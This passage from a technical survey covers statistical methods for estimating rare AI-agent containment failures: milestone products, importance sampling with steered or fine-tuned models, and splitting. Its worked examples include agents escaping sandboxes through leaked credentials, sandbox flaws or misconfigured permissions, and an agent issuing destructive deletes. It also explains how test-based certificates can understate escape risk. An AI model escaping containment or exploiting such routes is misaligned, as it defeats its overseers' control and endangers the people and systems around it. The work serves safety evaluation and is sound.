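That precision is of little use if the product of the milestone success rates differs from the success rate of complete runs. Højmark and colleagues compared the two on ten tasks for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, with 100 complete runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone. They chose tasks in which each part depended on the one before, which should favour the milestone method. When a complete run counted as a success only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order, the true rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on one task. When only the final answer counted, it fell outside on seven, and the method's estimates were consistently too low. On one task, which involved calculating quantities of freon, the milestone estimate was 56%, but agents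 got the right final answer in 91% of complete runs.

The estimates were too low because agents found other routes to the answer. The milestones describe only one route, so the product leaves out every run that took a different one. This error is dangerous for an agent in a sandbox, because any route out is a containment failure and the estimate would understate the risk. The error can also be large when success is rare. On the hardest task, the milestone method gave 0.1%, with an upper limit of 0.3%, while three of the 100 complete runs reached the right answer. Three successes are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, but even the lower end of an exact 95% interval, 0.6%, is above the method's upper limit.

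### What a failed attempt erases

The milestone method estimates the chance that an agent completes a task in one try, but a deployed agent may try many times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues work out what we can conclude about a long series of tries from a test in which every milestone attempt failed. They do this under different rules for how much progress a failure erases.

In their model, the agent has to pass k milestones in order. It has a budget of B attempts, each at a single milestone, and for now it passes any milestone with the same probability p. Under *full reset*, a failed attempt sends the agent back to the beginning, so it has to pass k milestones in a row to finish. Such a streak could start at any of B − k + 1 attempts, and each has a chance p^k of succeeding, so the chance of finishing is at most (B − k + 1)p^k, or about Bp^k.

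If the agent instead keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs k successes anywhere in the B attempts. There are about B^k/k! ways to choose which attempts succeed, so the chance is about (Bp)^k/k!. Both approximations hold when B is large, p is small and the result is small. The second also needs Bp to be small. For p = 0.001, four milestones and 100 attempts, the chance of finishing is about one in 10 billion under full reset and about four in a million if the agent keeps its progress.

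Many real tasks are in between, with checkpoints that save progress at some milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues divide the chain into a number of segments, a, and assume that a failure erases only the progress within the current segment. They then prove a bound that holds for any budget and for milestones of unequal difficulty:

P(finishing within B attempts) ≤ C(B − k + a, a) × p₁p₂…pₖ

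Here C(n, a) is the number of ways to choose a items from n. With one segment there is a full reset, and the first factor becomes B − k + 1. With k segments the agent keeps all its progress, and the first factor becomes C(B, k).

The proof is a counting argument. For any series of attempts in which the agent finishes, we list the attempt number at which it completed each segment. Subtracting the number of milestones up to that point from each entry gives the number of attempts wasted so far. This number never decreases from one segment to the next and cannot exceed B − k. Exactly C(B − k + a, a) sequences meet these conditions. Each sequence determines which k attempts made up the final, unbroken passes through the segments, and the probability that all of those attempts succeeded is at most p₁p₂…pₖ. Summing over the sequences gives the bound.

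A record with no successes puts an upper limit on the product p₁p₂…pₖ. If p is the same at every milestone, the chance of the 40 failures that Phuong and colleagues recorded is (1 − p)^40, which drops to 2.5% at p = 8.8%. Unequal probabilities could also have produced this record, but the product is largest when they are equal, at about 6 in 100,000.

Under full reset, (B − 3) times this product stays below 1% up to B = 169, so the counting argument certifies 169 attempts. The previous section's figure of 185 comes from a computer search over every combination of probabilities consistent with the record, and the same rule cannot certify 186. The counting argument's figure is slightly lower, probably because it leaves out the attempts the agent uses up on passes that fail partway. If the agent keeps its progress, the counting argument certifies nine attempts, and an exact calculation gives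 the earlier figure of ten.

Phuong and colleagues reported a limit of less than one in 2,700 for a single complete trial and made no claim about repeated attempts. To estimate the risk over repeated trials, a reader who took that figure as the risk per trial would still need to know what carries over from one trial to the next.

Additional testing helps far more under full reset. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give the budgets for four milestones that failure-free tests of different sizes would certify at the same risk and confidence.

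| Failed attempts at each milestone | Certified budget, full reset (counting bound) | Certified budget, progress kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Doubling the number of tests roughly halves the bound on each milestone's probability. Under full reset, this lowers the bound on the chance of finishing by a factor of about 2⁴, so the agent could have about 16 times as many attempts at the same risk. If the agent keeps its progress, the risk depends on Bp, so it could have only about twice as many.

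With checkpoints, a developer must also choose which milestones to test. If the agent passes each milestone with probability p, it needs about 1/p^ℓ attempts to complete a segment of ℓ milestones. When p is 1%, a single milestone after which the agent can save its progress takes about 100 attempts, and a segment of three takes about a million. Given 10,000 attempts, the agent will almost certainly pass the single milestone, so showing that it is hard adds very little. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, as the target risk becomes very small, the most efficient test divides nearly all its attempts equally among the milestones in segments that the agent is still unlikely to complete.

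The same counting applies to the running example. Suppose a containment failure requires four stages and each of the 2 billion deployed steps is an attempt at the next stage. The developer wants 95% confidence that the chance of any containment failure in the whole deployment is at most 5%.

| How long the agent's progress lasts | Failed stage attempts needed in testing, in total |
|---|---|
| Until the next failed attempt | About 1,340 |
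| Until the run ends | About 181,000 |
| Indefinitely, including across runs | About 4.4 billion |

Testing complete runs instead would take about 58 million clean runs of 2,000 steps each. The table also suggests giving every run a fresh sandbox, an empty memory and new credentials, which may put a developer in the middle row. Letting agents keep notes between runs may put the developer in the last row. Progress can also carry over unintentionally, as it did between the agents in AISI's exercise.

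### The conditions behind the certificate

A test of 1,340 attempts that covers 2 billion steps should arouse suspicion, since most of its power comes from its assumptions. The bound requires that the agent pass every stage in order and that no other route lead to the same result. It also requires that a failed attempt erase what the reset rule says it erases, and that every attempt count towards the budget. The results of Højmark and colleagues show that the conditions on order and routes often fail even for tasks that testers chose to suit them.

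The tested probabilities must also cap the agent's chances in deployment. The cap must hold after every complete history, including the agent's memory and any state in the surrounding software. If it does, the attempts need not be independent, and the agent may change its strategy as it goes.

A cap that holds only on average is not enough. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show this by applying the previous section's hidden condition to a series with two stages and two attempts, in which the agent keeps its progress. A hidden variable is 1 with probability r and otherwise 0, and it stays the same throughout the series. Every attempt succeeds if the variable is 1 and fails if it is 0. A tester who starts the agent afresh at either stage will find that it succeeds with probability r, so the average is r at both stages. The agent also passes both stages with probability r, because whenever it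 passes the first it is certain to pass the second. Treating the attempts as independent would give r² instead. For r = 1%, that is one in 10,000, when the true probability is one in 100.

A hidden variable like this could be a misconfigured permission. Suppose one sandbox in 10,000 has a misconfiguration that lets every attempt succeed, and attempts in all other sandboxes fail. A developer who makes the 1,340 test attempts from the table, each in a fresh sandbox, has an 87% chance of seeing no successes. In that case, the certificate bounds the chance of any containment failure in deployment at 5%. But if each of the million deployment runs uses a new sandbox, about 100 of them will have containment failures.

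The hidden variable can also make the calculation too pessimistic. In the two-stage example, an agent with independent chances of 1% would almost certainly finish given 1,000 attempts. The agent with the hidden variable would still finish only 1% of the time, because if its first attempt fails, all the others will too. For short series of attempts, though, a shared cause makes the multiplied figure far too low, and that is when a developer is most likely to find it reassuring.

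Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work by Bishop and Povyakalo on systems that fail only when every component fails. If the failures may depend on each other in any way, testing the components separately has no advantage over testing the whole system. The 40 failed attempts in the record from Phuong and colleagues would then limit the chance of passing all four milestones in one go to about 9%, much as 40 failed attempts at the whole task would. Assuming that the cap holds after every history lowers this limit by a factor of about 1,500, to about 6 in 100,000. The test results provide no support for that assumption.

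Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues define the *transport assumption* as the claim that deployment satisfies all these conditions with the probabilities measured in the test. Besides a shared cause, they mention two ways it can fail. The agent may improve over repeated attempts, or the prepared starting states may differ from the ones it reaches by itself. For example, an agent that finds a credential a tester left in a file is in a different situation from one that has spent 300 steps working out how to steal it.

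Højmark and colleagues reduced this last problem by starting later milestones from the agent's own successful attempts. A developer whose agent has never passed the first milestone has no successful attempts to start from, and so has to construct the starting point for every later milestone by hand.

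## Importance sampling: making failures common and correcting for it

A developer can build starting points by hand to test the late stages of a failure that the agent never reaches by itself. Importance sampling instead makes complete failures common by altering the agent or the situations it meets. The developer then counts the failures, giving each one less weight the more the alteration raised its probability.

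Let P(run) be the probability of a complete run under ordinary conditions, and Q(run) its probability under the altered version, called the *proposal*. The weight of a run is

w = P(run) / Q(run)

and the estimate of p from n runs of the proposal is

(w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + … + wₙΦₙ) / n

where Φᵢ is 1 if run i failed and 0 otherwise. If the alteration made a particular failure 1,000 times as likely, that failure counts as a thousandth of one.

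This estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it is right on average. The proposal produces a given run with probability Q(run), and that run contributes P(run)/Q(run) × Φ. The product of the two is P(run) × Φ, which sums to p over all possible runs. This requires Q(run) > 0 for every failing run that the ordinary agent could produce, which is called the *support condition*. If it does not hold, some failures can never appear in the test, and the estimate is too low on average. A proposal satisfies the condition if it can draw any token, but may violate it if its software discards unlikely tokens.

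The probability of an agent's run is the product of the model's probabilities for the tokens it wrote and the environment's probabilities for its responses. If the developer alters only the model, the environment's factors are the same in P and Q and cancel, so the developer doesn't need to know, for example, how likely a web server was to time out. The weight of the run is then the product, over every token the agent wrote, of the original model's probability divided by the altered model's. The developer gets the original model's probabilities by feeding it the transcript of the altered run.

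The best possible proposal is Q*(run) = P(run) × Φ / p. Under it, every run fails, and the different kinds of failure occur in the same proportions as in ordinary use. Every weight equals p, so a single run gives the right answer, and statisticians call Q* the *zero-variance* proposal. Constructing it requires already knowing p. A practical proposal should approximate it by making failures common while raising each failure's probability by about the same factor.

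The error has one part for each of these aims. If the proposal fails with probability r, Yang and colleagues show that the squared relative error of the estimate is

[(1 − r)/r + χ²/r] / n

The first term is large when failures are rare under the proposal. In the second term, χ² measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies different failures. It is the average of (w/w̄ − 1)² over failures under the proposal, where w̄ is their mean weight. For naive sampling, r = p and χ² = 0.

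### A small example

Suppose an agent can leave its sandbox in two ways. In ordinary use, it uses a leaked credential in 2 runs in a million and exploits a flaw in the sandbox in 8, so p is 10 in a million. The table compares two proposals, and the agent fails in half of the runs under each. For simplicity, all runs that take the same route have the same weight.

| Outcome of a run | Ordinary probability | Balanced proposal | Weight | Lopsided proposal | Weight |
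|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the credential | 2 in a million | 10% | 0.00002 | 50% | 0.000004 |
| Exploits the flaw | 8 in a million | 40% | 0.00002 | 1 in 10 million | 80 |
| No failure | 99.999% | 50% | not used | 50% | not used |

In 1,000 runs, the balanced proposal produces about 500 failures, each with a weight of 0.00002. The estimated failure rate is 500 × 0.00002 / 1,000, or 10 in a million, with a relative error of about 3%. Naive sampling would need about 100 million runs to be as precise.

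The lopsided proposal also produces about 500 failures in 1,000 runs, but in almost every such sample all of them use the credential. The estimate is then 500 × 0.000004 / 1,000, or 2 in a million, a fifth of the true value. The developer can't see this from the sample, because its weights are identical and the error calculated from them is again about 3%.

About one test in 10,000 would include a run that exploits the flaw. That run's weight of 80 would raise the estimate to about 8%, which is 8,000 times the true rate. These rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates, so the method is still unbiased, but its variance is 64 times that of naive sampling.

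### When the proposal misses a route to failure

Yang and colleagues call this problem *under-coverage*. It can arise easily, because the simplest way to make an agent fail more often is to amplify whichever failure is easiest to produce. An agent altered to use any credential it finds may escape that way before it has time to probe the sandbox, so the sample would contain fewer failures caused by probing. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, warns that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance.

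Researchers who test self-driving cars have studied the same danger. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai et al., 2021) shows that general-purpose methods can badly underestimate a failure probability while standard diagnostic checks detect no problem. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), an earlier paper on the same approach, explains that a proposal has to cover the most likely points in every separate part of the failure region.

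Their remedy is to first train a classifier to recognise dangerous conditions, designed so that its only mistakes are to call safe conditions dangerous. They then build a proposal that covers everything the classifier marks as dangerous, which gives an upper bound on p instead of an estimate. The guarantee that the classifier misses no failures relies on the assumption that, roughly, increasing any input never turns a failure into a success. This may be reasonable for inputs such as how hard the car in front brakes, but the texts an agent can write have no such ordering.

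Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) showed in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that avoiding this problem takes about e^D runs in many settings. D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the proposal from the ideal one, calculated as the average of ln(w/p) over failures as they occur in ordinary use. For the lopsided proposal, e^D is about 280,000 runs.

That number of runs would still have only a 3% chance of including the flaw. The rule works well when ln(w/p) is similar for most failures, but here it takes two very different values, and the average is close to neither. In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) found the exact condition for the estimate to settle on the right value, which is that n must become far larger than w/p for nearly all ordinary failures. In naive sampling every weight is 1, so n has to be far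 above 1/p, which is 100,000 here. With the lopsided proposal, w/p is 8 million for the 80% of failures that exploit the flaw.

The usual diagnostic for importance sampling is the *effective sample size*, calculated from the weights of the failing runs as

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of failures. If one weight is much larger than the rest, it is close to 1. In a typical test, the lopsided proposal has an effective sample size of 500 out of 500, because the sample doesn't include the run whose large weight would lower it. Over all the runs that the proposal could produce, the ratio is 1/(1 + χ²), or about one in 3.2 million. Yang and colleagues note that the effective sample size in their own method can also remain high, however much probability lies on routes that the sample has missed.

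A low effective sample size is therefore a reason to distrust an estimate, but a high one is only weak evidence that the estimate is accurate. The condition found by Beh and colleagues suggests a better check for a developer who has a transcript of a real failure, perhaps from an incident. If that transcript's weight under the proposal is far above the weights of the sampled transcripts, the proposal gives too little probability to that route to failure. The check can't reveal routes for which nobody has a transcript.

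### Why long runs are hard

A run's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. Suppose a proposal changes each step only slightly, so that the weight of a single step averages 1 and its *second moment*, the average of its square, is 1.01. If the steps are independent, the second moment for a run of 2,000 steps is 1.01^2000, or about 4 × 10^8. Even if every altered run failed, for reasons unrelated to these small changes, the developer would need about 440 million runs to reduce the relative error to 100%.

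| Altered steps in a run | Second moment of the run's weight | Typical weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 500 | 145 | 0.08 |
| 2,000 | 440 million | 1 in 21,000 |

The last column assumes that the logarithm of each step's weight is normally distributed. The average weight is 1 in every row, but over 2,000 steps that average comes from a few runs with enormous weights, which a test of ordinary size will not include. Estimates from long runs are therefore also usually too low.

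The second moment overstates how many runs a rough estimate needs. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes that the typical error can be moderate even if the second moment is infinite, provided that the sample is large enough for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D. In the last row, e^D is about 21,000. A test with that many runs would typically give about half the true value, because roughly half of the total comes from runs with weights so large that the test would typically miss them. But an agent's step usually contains many tokens, each with its own ratio. If the second moment were 1.01 per token and each step had 100 tokens, 20 steps would already be as bad as the last row.

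Researchers in reinforcement learning face this difficulty when they use records of one decision-making policy to estimate how another would perform. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) explains that the variance of the estimate can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

One way developers can shorten the product is to stop multiplying at the first containment failure, because nothing afterwards changes whether the run failed. This never increases the variance when estimating the chance of a single event. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) found in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that the corresponding method does not always help in the more general problem, where rewards accumulate during a task.

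A more powerful remedy is to alter only a few decisions. At each step where the proposal uses the original model, the ratio is exactly 1. If the developer alters only 20 of 2,000 steps, the first row of the table applies instead of the last. But the developer has to know which 20 steps matter, and a failure that depends on an unusual choice at any other step remains as rare as before.

A developer can also limit the weights by mixing in ordinary runs. If a randomly chosen tenth of the test runs use the original agent throughout, Q(run) is at least a tenth of P(run), so no weight can exceed 10. To calculate the weights, the developer has to calculate every run's probability under both models. Mixing would cut the weight of 80 in the lopsided proposal to about 9. It prevents the estimate from being much less reliable than naive sampling, but a test of 1,000 runs would still have only about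 a 0.1% chance of including the missing route, so finding it would take luck or a better proposal.

### Steered models

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to estimate how often a chat model answers a given question harmfully. They first used ordinary sampling on 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it always chose its most likely token. When it answered each question 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

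Their proposals use *steering*, which shifts the numbers a model computes internally while it writes to make a certain kind of answer more likely. The steered model only supplies samples, and the weights convert its failure rate into an estimate for the original model. A proposal has three settings: the strength of the steering; the number of opening tokens the steered model writes before the original takes over, which limits the number of altered decisions; and the share of the original model's probabilities mixed in at each token, which limits the weight at that token.

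Stronger steering produces more harmful answers but also moves the model further from the original, so the settings need to balance the two. Angell and colleagues choose them with the *cross-entropy method*, which looks for the proposal closest to the zero-variance one. They collect answers using randomly chosen settings, and keep the harmful ones with their weights. For each candidate combination of settings, they then calculate

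the sum of w × ln Q(answer) over the harmful answers

where Q is the candidate's probability for that answer, and select the combination with the highest total. Trying another combination requires no new answers, only new probabilities for the old ones. They chose the settings on a tenth of the questions and used the resulting proposal for all of them. A kind of harmful answer that never appears in the initial collection has no influence on the choice, so this procedure can also miss a route.

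The researchers tested five models with 1 billion to about 14 billion parameters. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples, and it could estimate probabilities near 10^−4 from about 500 answers. Results were similar for flattery and invented facts, with a larger advantage for the rarer behaviour.

The comparison cannot show whether the method works for much rarer answers. At a probability of 10^−4, 10,000 ordinary samples contain one harmful answer on average, and 37% of the time they contain none. Angell and colleagues also excluded any question for which the ordinary samples contained no harmful answers. For one question, their estimate for the model Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion. That may be correct, or it may be too low because the steered model missed the harmful answers that Phi-4 would be most likely to give.

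Rewording a question sometimes changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For the same Phi-4 question, the most dangerous of 25 ordinary rewordings had an estimated probability of 1.5 in 1,000. Naive sampling can check probabilities this large, and it supported the general pattern. In a subset of 100 questions, each tried 100 times, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 5% of the original questions and 31% of the most dangerous rewordings. An estimate for one fixed question is therefore a poor guide to the risk across a population of users. The researchers use extreme value methods to extrapolate to unseen questions.

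All the tests involved single answers from models that did not reason at length first. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend the estimator to conversations by multiplying the weights across the model's turns, but they did not test the extension.

### Searching for a proposal by changing the model

Steering needs examples of the behaviour to find the right direction, and the cross-entropy method needs at least some failures. *Iterative Unalignment* (September 2026) requires neither. Yang and colleagues copy the model, gradually change the copy's parameters (the numbers learned in training) until the event becomes common, and then use the copy as the proposal.

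To guide the search, they use a *surrogate*, a score that provides information even when no failure has occurred. In most of their experiments, the event is that a certain rare token appears somewhere in the output. The surrogate is the average log probability that the copy assigns to this token at each position, which can rise long before the token first appears. Each round of training has four parts:

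1. The copy writes 128 outputs.
2. The program calculates the surrogate for each output and subtracts a penalty for departing from the original model.
3. It changes the copy's parameters slightly to raise the result.
4. It adjusts the strength of the penalty according to the effective sample size. If the weights are too uneven, the penalty becomes stronger, and if they are more even than necessary, it becomes weaker.

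After 300 rounds, the researchers fix the copy's parameters and draw fresh outputs for the estimate.

The penalty is meant to stop the copy from concentrating on a few easy failures. Yang and colleagues penalise the *reverse* Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log of the ratio of the copy's probability to the original's and can be measured well from the copy's own outputs. They sum it over every token, including in outputs that do not contain the event. They do not penalise χ² directly, although it appears in the error formula, because most of it comes from failures that the copy seldom produces. A batch of outputs usually lacks these failures, so measured χ² is least reliable when coverage is worst. With a fixed penalty strength, the copy either collapsed onto a few outputs or barely made the event more likely, so the strength has to adapt.

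No penalty can correct for a route to failure that the surrogate leaves out. The surrogate can safely favour some harmless runs, because these only use extra computing time, but it has to favour every important kind of failure. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. The failure requires the delete command, so a surrogate could score that command alone, although it would also favour attempts without the required permissions. A common necessary step may be hard to find when containment can fail by many unrelated routes.

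Testing such a method requires knowing the true probabilities. For a single rare token, Yang and colleagues could calculate them without waiting for the token to appear. They generated about a million ordinary outputs and, at every position before the token's first appearance, recorded the probability that the model assigned to the token. Summing these probabilities along each output and averaging the sums over all outputs gives an unbiased estimate of p. For the rarest events, with probabilities of a few in a billion, the standard error was about 1%.

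They measured accuracy with the *quantile log error*, which is the 95th percentile of

|log₁₀(estimate / true value)|

over repeated estimates. An error of 1 means that 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. The more familiar mean squared error can make a bad method look good here. An estimate far below the truth adds at most 1 to the squared relative error, while the huge overestimates that would reveal the problem are too rare to appear in the comparison. On the logarithmic scale, an estimate ten times too low counts as much as one ten times too high, and an estimate of zero counts as infinitely wrong.

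The experiments covered 319 events with probabilities down to about 10^−9. For single tokens with probabilities between 10^−8 and 10^−7 in GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, importance sampling was on average more than 800 times as efficient as naive sampling at every level of accuracy tested, including the compute used to train the copy. For outputs of 50 tokens, estimating a probability to within a factor of ten took about 37 minutes of computing instead of 25 days. After training, 128 outputs were enough to estimate probabilities below 10^−7 with an average quantile log error of 1.17, a factor of about 15.

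The gains were much smaller for events that required three words. The table gives results for GPT-2 Small at a quantile log error of 1.

| Event | Probability | Outputs needed, naive sampling | Outputs needed after training the copy | Gain including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare token in 50 | 10^−8 to 10^−7 | 92 million | 1,103 | 949-fold |
| Three words in order, in 10 tokens | 1.25 × 10^−6 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
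| Three words in any order, in 10 tokens | 3.7 × 10^−6 | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11-fold |
| Three common words in any order, in 10 tokens | 0.0066 | 455 | 256 | None (about 146 times the cost) |

Part of the difference arises because the three-word events are less rare, so naive sampling needs fewer outputs for them. For outputs of 10 tokens, training the copy takes about as much compute as generating 46,000 ordinary outputs, so the method saves compute only when an event is rare. Word order also matters, because the copy has to cover more ways of producing the event if the words can appear in any order. A containment failure that combines several actions is more like these harder cases than like a single token.

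Some other methods failed on the same events. Dorman and colleagues sample rare outputs by repeatedly cutting a text at a random point, writing a new ending and favouring changes that raise a score. Their method used slightly more compute than Iterative Unalignment but found no events rarer than about 10^−5, even though its usual diagnostic showed no problem.

Iterative Unalignment has so far worked only on small models and short outputs. The larger of its two models, Gemma-2, has about 2.6 billion parameters, and its outputs were 10 tokens long. An agent run of 2,000 steps with 100 tokens each would contain 200,000 tokens, 4,000 times as many as the longest outputs tested. The regularly updated penalty kept the results stable between 10 and 50 tokens, but this gives little reason to expect stable results for runs that long. The surrogates also closely matched the events, and in a preliminary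 test the error grew as the match worsened.

Only the text that a model writes adds factors to the weight, not the text it reads. A developer could therefore save an agent's state late in a run and use importance sampling to estimate the chance that the agent fails within its next 50 tokens. That would give the risk from only one saved state, and the developer would still have to find out how often agents reach states as dangerous as that one.

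### Altering the environment instead of the model

The developer can also leave the agent unchanged and change how often it encounters dangerous situations. In the earlier example, one sandbox in 10,000 has a misconfigured permission that lets every escape attempt succeed. If the developer puts the misconfiguration into half of the test sandboxes, each failure there has a weight of (1/10,000) / (1/2), or 1/5,000. 1,000 runs will then produce about 500 failures, which gives an estimated failure rate of about 1 in 10,000.

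The weight contains one ratio however long the run lasts, so the growth with horizon disappears. The method also works when the developer cannot see the model's token probabilities. However, the developer has to know how often each situation occurs in deployment and has to have thought of the misconfiguration beforehand. Changing the environment also does not make the model's rare choices in ordinary situations more frequent.

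Safety engineers developed this approach for self-driving cars because they could not fully analyse the software or wait for enough accidents on the road. In a typical setup described by Arief and colleagues, the car's software drives through a simulated world. The testers treat the software as a black box, but they know the probability distribution of the surrounding conditions and can make dangerous ones more common. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* credits Wu and Hilton with a similar use of importance sampling for language models, in which the inputs are random and the model's response to each input is fixed.

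An agent's response is usually not fixed, and this changes the best proposal. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, considered a tester who can choose the starting conditions x but cannot control the randomness of the agent or the environment afterwards. If f(x) is the chance of failure from x, the proposal with the lowest variance chooses x with probability proportional to

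√f(x) × P(x)

The square root spreads the tests more widely than f(x) itself would. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that one task in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the agent fails on a tenth of the dangerous tasks and one in 10 million of the others. The formula then assigns half of the runs to dangerous tasks. Reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 3,900 runs, compared with about a million under naive sampling.

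In practice, nobody knows f(x), and a good agent fails too rarely to provide enough data to learn it. Uesato and colleagues solved this by training a predictor on earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often. One of the agents they tested drove a simulated car on randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing, and it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. To choose each test, their program drew ordinary starting conditions until it accepted one, and the predictor's output determined the probability of accepting each.

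For the car, their method needed 750 episodes to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, compared with 11,000 for naive sampling, a reduction of about 14-fold. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 instead of 510,000, a reduction of about 34-fold. When the goal was only to find one failure, the reductions were 198-fold and 3,100-fold. Finding a failure is much easier than estimating the failure rate because any route to failure is enough, while an estimate has to cover all the routes in roughly the right proportions.

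If the predictor scores a dangerous starting condition too low, the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues thought their predictor was more likely to score conditions too high, because it learned from weaker agents than the one being tested. They also suggested running naive sampling alongside importance sampling and using the naive result if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

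The approach assumes that weaker agents fail in the same kinds of situations as the final one. This held for the car and the humanoid, which kept the same task and abilities throughout training. A developer of language-model agents could similarly use failures of older models to decide which tasks to test most. But a more capable model may escape through a flaw that its predecessors couldn't exploit, and their failures would then give the predictor no basis for selecting the tasks where that flaw matters.

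## Splitting: continuing the runs that come closest to failure

Splitting leaves the agent and its environment unchanged. The developer starts ordinary runs, watches for those that move towards a containment failure, and copies them at that point. Each copy continues with fresh randomness, so two copies of one run can end differently. Most of the test budget then goes to situations where failure is fairly likely. The developer corrects for the copying when calculating the failure rate.

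The developer needs a *progress score*, a number that measures how close a partial run is to a containment failure. The developer also chooses m levels of this score, the last of which is the failure itself. Let Aₖ be the event that a run reaches level k at some step before it ends. A run that jumps to a higher level counts as having reached all the lower ones. Every run in A₂ is then also in A₁, so P(A₂) equals P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁). Applying the same rule at each level gives

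p = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(Aₘ given Aₘ₋₁)

*Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026), which applies the idea to communication networks, describes the simplest version, with levels fixed in advance:

1. Start N ordinary runs and continue each until it reaches the first level or ends. Save a checkpoint of every run that reaches the level, with everything needed to restart it.
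2. Draw N starting points at random from the saved checkpoints, allowing repeats. Continue a copy from each until it reaches the second level or ends, and save the successes.
3. Repeat this at every level. At the last one, the successes are failures of the system.
4. Divide the number of successes at each level by N, and multiply these fractions.

The milestone method multiplies success rates in the same way, but splitting starts each stage from states the agent reached by itself, in roughly the proportions it reaches them. Splitting also counts every route to failure that the developer can detect, not just one.

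*Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) traces splitting to Kahn and Harris, who introduced it in 1951 to estimate how many particles pass through a barrier that stops nearly all of them.

### Six levels of one in ten

Suppose a developer chooses six levels, and a run has a 10% chance of reaching each one from the one before. The failure probability is then 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 1,000 continuations at each level, about 100 succeed, and each measured fraction has a squared relative error of

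(1 − 0.1) / (0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009

If the stages are independent, the squared relative error of the product is approximately the sum of these squared errors, which is 0.054. The relative error is therefore √0.054, or about 23%. Naive sampling would need about 18 million complete runs for the same precision, while splitting uses 6,000 continuations, each no longer than a complete run.

In the running example, the developer's 1.5 million steps would be enough for at least 125 continuations at each level, even if every one lasted 2,000 steps. The estimate would be imprecise, with a relative error of roughly 70%, but 750 ordinary runs of the same length would have a 99.9% chance of not producing a one-in-a-million failure.

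The next table divides 6,000 continuations among different numbers of levels, always for a failure probability of one in a million.

| Levels | Chance of reaching each level | Continuations at each level | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (naive sampling) | 1 in a million | 6,000 | 1,290% |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 82% |
| 3 | 1% | 2,000 | 39% |
| 6 | 10% | 1,000 | 23% |
| 12 | 32% | 500 | 23% |
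| 60 | 79% | 100 | 39% |

With two levels, there is a 5% chance at each level that no run gets through, which makes the estimate zero. Dengler, Budde and Carnevali (2026) describe the same trade-off in *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*. Most runs die out if there are too few levels, and the overhead grows if there are too many. Any number of levels from about 6 to 12 gives similar results.

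The 23% assumes that every state saved at a level has the same chance of reaching the next one, but real states differ. Copies also share their past, so if the developer draws the starting points at random, the 100 or so failures at the end descend from only about 27 of the 1,000 original runs. If some tasks are much more dangerous than others, 27 runs are a small sample of the tasks. The estimate is still right on average, but its error is larger than the formula gives. A developer can measure the real error by repeating the procedure several times from the beginning and comparing the results.

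### Letting the samples set the levels

Developers rarely know beforehand which score a tenth of the runs will reach. Au and Beck addressed this problem in 2001 with *subset simulation*, which engineers have since used to estimate how often structures fail. Cérou and Guyader published *adaptive multilevel splitting* in 2007, and *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) treats the two as the same method.

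In a typical version, the program draws 1,000 complete samples, scores them, and sets the first level at the score that the top 100 exceed. It then produces 1,000 new samples above that level by copying the 100 and making small random changes to each copy, rejecting any change that takes a sample below the level. A further acceptance rule keeps the samples in the proportions they would ordinarily have above that level. The program repeats this until a level reaches the failure threshold. The estimated failure probability is the share of the last samples that fail, multiplied by 0.1 once for each completed level.

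Each tenfold drop in the failure probability therefore adds one more level, whereas naive sampling needs ten times as many runs. For a probability of one in 100,000, *SCARCE* estimates that splitting needs roughly 100,000 samples instead of 10 million. Using the same samples to choose the levels and estimate the probability can introduce a small bias, which shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

### Weighted Ensemble

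Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted a related method that Huber and Kim devised for physical simulations in 1996. It has no levels that a run must pass. The program starts N answers to one prompt, gives each a weight of 1/N, and pauses them all at regular checkpoints:

1. The original model extends every partial answer to the next checkpoint.
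2. The program sorts the partial answers into groups that should have similar chances of ending in the rare event.
3. It gives each occupied group about the same number of places. It fills these by drawing from the group's members in proportion to their weights, and divides the group's total weight equally among the places.
4. After the last checkpoint, the model finishes the answers, and the program adds up the weights of those in which the event occurred.

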